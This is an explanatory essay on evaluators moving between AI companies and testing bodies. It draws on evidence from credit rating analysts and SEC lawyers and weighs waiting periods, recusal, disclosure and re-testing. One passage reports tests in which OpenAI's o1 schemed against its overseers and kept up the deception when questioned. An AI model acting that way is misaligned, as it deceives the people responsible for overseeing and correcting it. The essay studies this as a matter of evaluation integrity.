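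## Evaluators who go to work for the firms they evaluate

An evaluator who leaves her team may take a job at a company whose models she has tested. Such moves, in either direction, are known as the revolving door. The prospect of such a move can affect tests before anyone resigns, because an evaluator who hopes to join a company will care what it thinks of her reports.

Economists make two opposite predictions about an evaluator who might later work for the company she evaluates. She may go easy on the company in the hope of a job, which researchers call rent seeking or a quid pro quo. Under the human capital hypothesis, she may instead work harder and find more faults, because companies want to hire people with proven skill.

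### The value of impressing a future employer

Kempf (2017), in *The Job Rating Game*, sets out the human capital hypothesis in a short model. An analyst at a credit rating agency, which grades how likely borrowers are to repay, receives fixed pay *w*. Her effort *e* costs her *C*(*e*) and gives her a chance *p*(*e*) of a job at an investment bank that would improve her prospects by *G*. She chooses the effort that maximises *w* + *p*(*e*)*G* − *C*(*e*), so she works until

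*C*′(*e*) = *p*′(*e*)*G*.

The left side is the cost of a little more effort. The right side is how much that effort raises her chance of getting the job, multiplied by the value of the job. A better outside job therefore makes her work harder, even if the rating agency pays nothing extra for accuracy. The effect is strongest for someone with about an even chance of an offer, because a person who is certain to get one or has no hope of one gains little by trying harder.

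The bank in this model hires only on measured performance. If an evaluator could also win favour by being lenient, she would have to consider how other employers might react. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company job is worth $500,000 to her and she has a 2 per cent chance of getting one at each of five companies. If she is lenient with one company, her chance there rises to 5 per cent, but the other four see a weak report and her chance at each falls to 1 per cent. Her total chance drops from 10 to 9 per cent, so leniency loses her $5,000 on average. With only two companies, her total chance would rise from 4 to 6 per cent, and she would gain $10,000 on average.

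### Credit analysts

Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, examined whether credit analysts gave lenient ratings to companies that later hired them. A company's rating may also rise because its finances have improved, so they compared the analysts' ratings with those of benchmark agencies. For example, if an analyst's agency raised a company's rating by two steps before the company hired her and the benchmark agency raised it by one, the extra step would count as inflation.

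The researchers found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before changing jobs. They found no evidence that the same analysts inflated the ratings of other companies, so general leniency does not explain the result. Market measures of credit quality also suggest that the inflated ratings became less informative, so the analysts do not seem to have noticed strengths in these companies that other agencies had missed.

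The comparison cannot show the analysts' motives, because someone who sincerely admires a company may both rate it too highly and apply for a job there. The comparison also covers only analysts who joined a company they had rated, so it provides little evidence about those who hoped for other jobs.

Kempf studied a wider group of 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and 24,406 of their ratings of securities backed by pools of loans, issued between 2000 and 2009. She measured accuracy by how much a separate team at Moody's later revised the ratings, and compared analysts who rated similar products at the same time. Those who were one standard deviation more accurate than average were 78 per cent more likely to move to a prestigious investment bank, an increase from about 7 to 12.5 per cent in any given period.

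More accurate analysts may simply be more capable, so Kempf (2019), in a later summary of *The Job Rating Game*, also estimated how job prospects affected the same person's work. She used changes in banks' demand for staff and the departures of colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year but rated other products. Both methods implied that accuracy improved by 38 to 44 per cent when the likelihood of being hired rose by one standard deviation.

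Kempf also found some favouritism. Optimistic ratings did not improve an analyst's job prospects in general, but optimism about one bank's deals did improve the chance of a job at that bank. According to ProMarket, analysts also began to do worse at rating their future employers' securities just before they left Moody's.

Kempf suggests that studies of the revolving door disagree largely because they follow different people. Studies that count all moves tend to find that the evaluators who moved did better work, while studies that count only moves to firms the evaluator had dealt with tend to find that the evaluator favoured those firms. Analysts at Moody's were almost four times more likely to be hired by a bank whose products they were not rating than by one whose products they were, so the incentive to be accurate probably outweighed the incentive to please a particular bank.

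### Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sues companies that break securities law, and many of its lawyers later join firms that defend such companies. deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) asked in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* whether these lawyers had been gentler than their colleagues while at the SEC. The study's 2014 manuscript, *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, covers 336 lawyers and 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By 2011, about 31 per cent of the lawyers had left for private law firms, and 58 per cent were still at the SEC.

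The researchers looked at the damages, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. Counting wins would have revealed little, because 93 per cent of the cases ended in a settlement. In cases that involved damages, lawyers who later joined private firms had obtained higher amounts. They did not differ on the other two measures.

The difference was clearer for lawyers whose new firms often opposed the SEC, and on average the firms that opposed it most often had hired its tougher lawyers. The researchers counted how many of the cases in their sample each firm had defended. One additional case, equivalent to moving from the median to the 75th percentile, was associated with 28 per cent higher damages, a 6.8 per cent increase in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 per cent increase in the likelihood of a charge against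 the chief executive.

There were some signs of favours. Among lawyers who later joined these specialist firms, those based in Washington had weaker results on some measures, as did those who joined firms with many former SEC staff.

The study's main gap is that lawyers entered the sample only after the SEC had decided to sue, so it would miss any case that someone had talked colleagues out of bringing. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the watchdog group POGO, raised this objection in The New York Times, saying his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. The study also covers only trial lawyers in accounting cases and cannot fully separate effort from ability. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

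An AI evaluator has similar opportunities before there are any results. She can leave a dangerous ability out of the test plan, or stop trying to improve a model's performance after two days instead of ten. A study that compared only published results would miss both choices.

### Moves between AI companies and their evaluators

Well-known people have moved in both directions between evaluators and the firms they evaluate. Some went to government institutes and others to private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models deceive people.

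| Person | Earlier employer | Later employer |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI and Google DeepMind | UK AI Security Institute |
| Beth Barnes | OpenAI | METR, which she founded |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI | AVERI, an auditing nonprofit |
| Collin Burns | Anthropic | CAISI, briefly as director |
| Elizabeth Kelly | US AI Safety Institute | Anthropic |
| Tomek Korbak | UK AI Security Institute | OpenAI |
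| Mikita Balesni | Apollo Research | OpenAI |

These are individual examples, so they do not show which direction is more common. There seems to be no study of whether evaluators who later joined an AI company had tested its models more gently or harshly than their colleagues did.

In December 2024, Balesni was among the Apollo researchers who reported that OpenAI's o1 model sometimes schemed against its overseers in tests and usually kept up the deception when questioned. OpenAI later hired Balesni anyway. This fits the idea that companies hire evaluators for their skill, but one unflattering report is weak evidence, and outsiders do not know when Balesni first considered working there.

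Kempf's explanation is more worrying for AI than for Moody's. A Moody's analyst could impress dozens of banks without rating their products. The UK institute tests models from several of the few leading developers, so its staff will probably have dealt with most of the companies that could hire them to do similar work. Companies also pay more than government, which makes the next job more valuable and strengthens both the incentive to please and the incentive to show skill.

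On the other hand, an individual AI evaluator may find it harder to favour a company, because teams usually write the reports and a colleague who reruns a test can notice a surprisingly low score. Teamwork also makes the effect harder to study. Researchers could compare what evaluators reported with abilities that other people later found in the same models, but they would need to know who designed and ran each test. The institutes could keep that record without publishing it.

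### The case for circulation

People who have built models at a company know which internal results to ask for, but they may be too sympathetic to their old colleagues. deHaan and colleagues checked for this in a smaller sample of 195 pairings of a lawyer with a case, and found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and the rest. However, an AI researcher may still own shares in a former employer, a financial interest that those lawyers may not have had.

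Some people leave companies because they have become more worried. Irving wrote that safety work in AI companies also speeds up AI progress. He thought the arguments for doing it anyway were often correct but found them "uneasy to live in day to day". Someone with that view seems unlikely to judge companies too leniently, though they may have to guard against judging them too harshly.

Former evaluators can also make companies more careful. Kempf cites Forster and Shive, who found that financial firms took significantly less risk after hiring former regulators. The firms that hired them may have already decided to be cautious, so the hires may not have caused the change. Still, someone who has spent years testing finished models is well placed to suggest tests during training, when changes are easier to make.

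Korbak had worked for an outside evaluator before he became OpenAI's contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation, so he presumably knew what METR would need. This experience did not protect him from dismissal in the dispute over sensitive information.

Evaluators also take confidential knowledge to their new jobs. The AI Security Institute says its work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches". An evaluator who leaves the institute for OpenAI may know how Anthropic protects an unreleased model. She must keep that confidential, but she cannot forget it when her new team discusses a similar design. Companies that expect this may show evaluators less, which would make everyone's tests worse.

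An evaluator can get some inside knowledge without hiring former company staff. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its systems in October 2026, which raised questions about independence. Visiting researchers learn how the current systems work, whereas a former employee's knowledge soon goes out of date. But visiting researchers also spend more time with people who might later offer them a job.

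### Waiting periods

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes cooling-off periods for people moving between AI companies and auditors in either direction. The effect of a cooling-off period depends on whether it bans people from taking a job or from contacting former colleagues.

Former senior SEC officials may not appear before the SEC for clients for one year. But POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* notes that Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement, could still give his new firm "behind-the-scenes" advice during that time. Such a rule limits the influence of former officials, but it does much less to stop serving officials from favouring a future employer, because the employer can still hire them immediately.

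*Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, by Emery and Faccio, provides some support for limits on influence. Emery and Faccio examined the careers of 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 firms. Firms were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a regulator who had left an agency within the previous two years. The appointees may have used their connections or just known how to write a good bid.

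A ban on taking the job would deal with leniency more directly, but could make recruitment much harder. Suppose a specialist earns £145,000 a year on a two-year contract at the UK institute and must then wait a year before joining an AI company. If she finds no other work while she waits, her average pay over the three years is about £96,700. She might avoid the loss by working at a university or nonprofit. The institute could also pay people while they wait, which for ten such leavers a year would cost £1.45 million in salaries, about 2 per cent of its annual budget.

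Kempf warns that a broad ban on such moves would weaken the incentive to do accurate work, and suggests that a narrower ban might cover only firms the analyst has recently rated. In AI, a narrow ban could be almost as restrictive as a broad one, because an evaluator may have tested models from most of the leading companies within a year. One compromise would be to apply the ban only to people who designed the tests or approved the conclusions.

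Rules about conflicts of interest can drive out good people, as they did on Wall Street. A study published by the Cato Institute found that the share of investment banks' star analysts who left rose from 5.1 per cent to 11.8 per cent after rules separated their research from investment banking, which cut their pay. Those rules affected analysts' current pay rather than their next job, so they are only a rough guide to how many evaluators a waiting period would drive out.

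Making people wait before they join an evaluator also has a drawback. A one-year wait could have delayed Irving's arrival in London until 2025, after the institute had done much of its early work. The White House went further than a waiting period with Burns, who lost the post of CAISI director because he had worked at Anthropic.

### Recusal, disclosure and better senior posts

American federal employees, including those at CAISI, must generally recuse themselves from matters affecting a company once they start seeking a job there. Former SEC staff may never represent clients before the agency on matters in which they participated personally and substantially.

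Recusal burdens recruits less than a waiting period because they can still take the next job, but it can leave a small team short of evaluators. If a team has three cybersecurity evaluators, one of whom used to work at Anthropic and another of whom is applying there, only one can test Anthropic's next model. The rule may also exclude the person who knows the model best. A milder version would let the former employee explain the system to colleagues, who would do the scoring and draw the conclusions. Recusal does little to stop an evaluator from being lenient now if they plan to apply to the firm next year.

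Disclosure is less burdensome and makes later checks possible. Former SEC staff must file a statement if they represent clients before the agency within two years of leaving, even on cases they never worked on. American law also requires credit rating agencies to disclose when analysts take jobs at companies they helped to rate. Cornaggia and colleagues used these disclosures to study the problem.

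An evaluator who goes to work for a company she has evaluated needs to disclose when the job talks began and which of the company's models she had tested by then. This takes away little of her privacy if her new employer is already publicly known. Some people voluntarily disclose more. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained why he moved from a funder of AI safety work to a company, and mentioned that he had shown the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it.

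Rating agencies must also carry out a "look-back" review when an analyst leaves. Federal Financial Analytics (2014) summarises the rule as requiring an agency to re-rate a security if it discovers a conflict. AI evaluators could rerun a sample of a departing employee's recent tests. This would take staff time but would not stop anyone from changing jobs. It would be less useful if the company had already released the model, though a failed test could still lead to stronger safeguards.

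Better senior posts would reduce the appeal of leaving without restricting anyone. In Kempf's model, a better career at the agency makes *G* smaller, which weakens the temptation to please a bank. It also weakens the incentive to impress a bank with accurate ratings, so the agency has to reward accuracy itself. Kempf found no significant link between accuracy and internal promotion among the structured finance analysts she studied at Moody's, which suggests that Moody's did not do this. An AI institute that created well-paid senior testing posts and filled them by length of service would keep more people but might get less careful work from them. It would do better to promote evaluators whose findings had held up when other people tested the same models, including findings that had annoyed a company.
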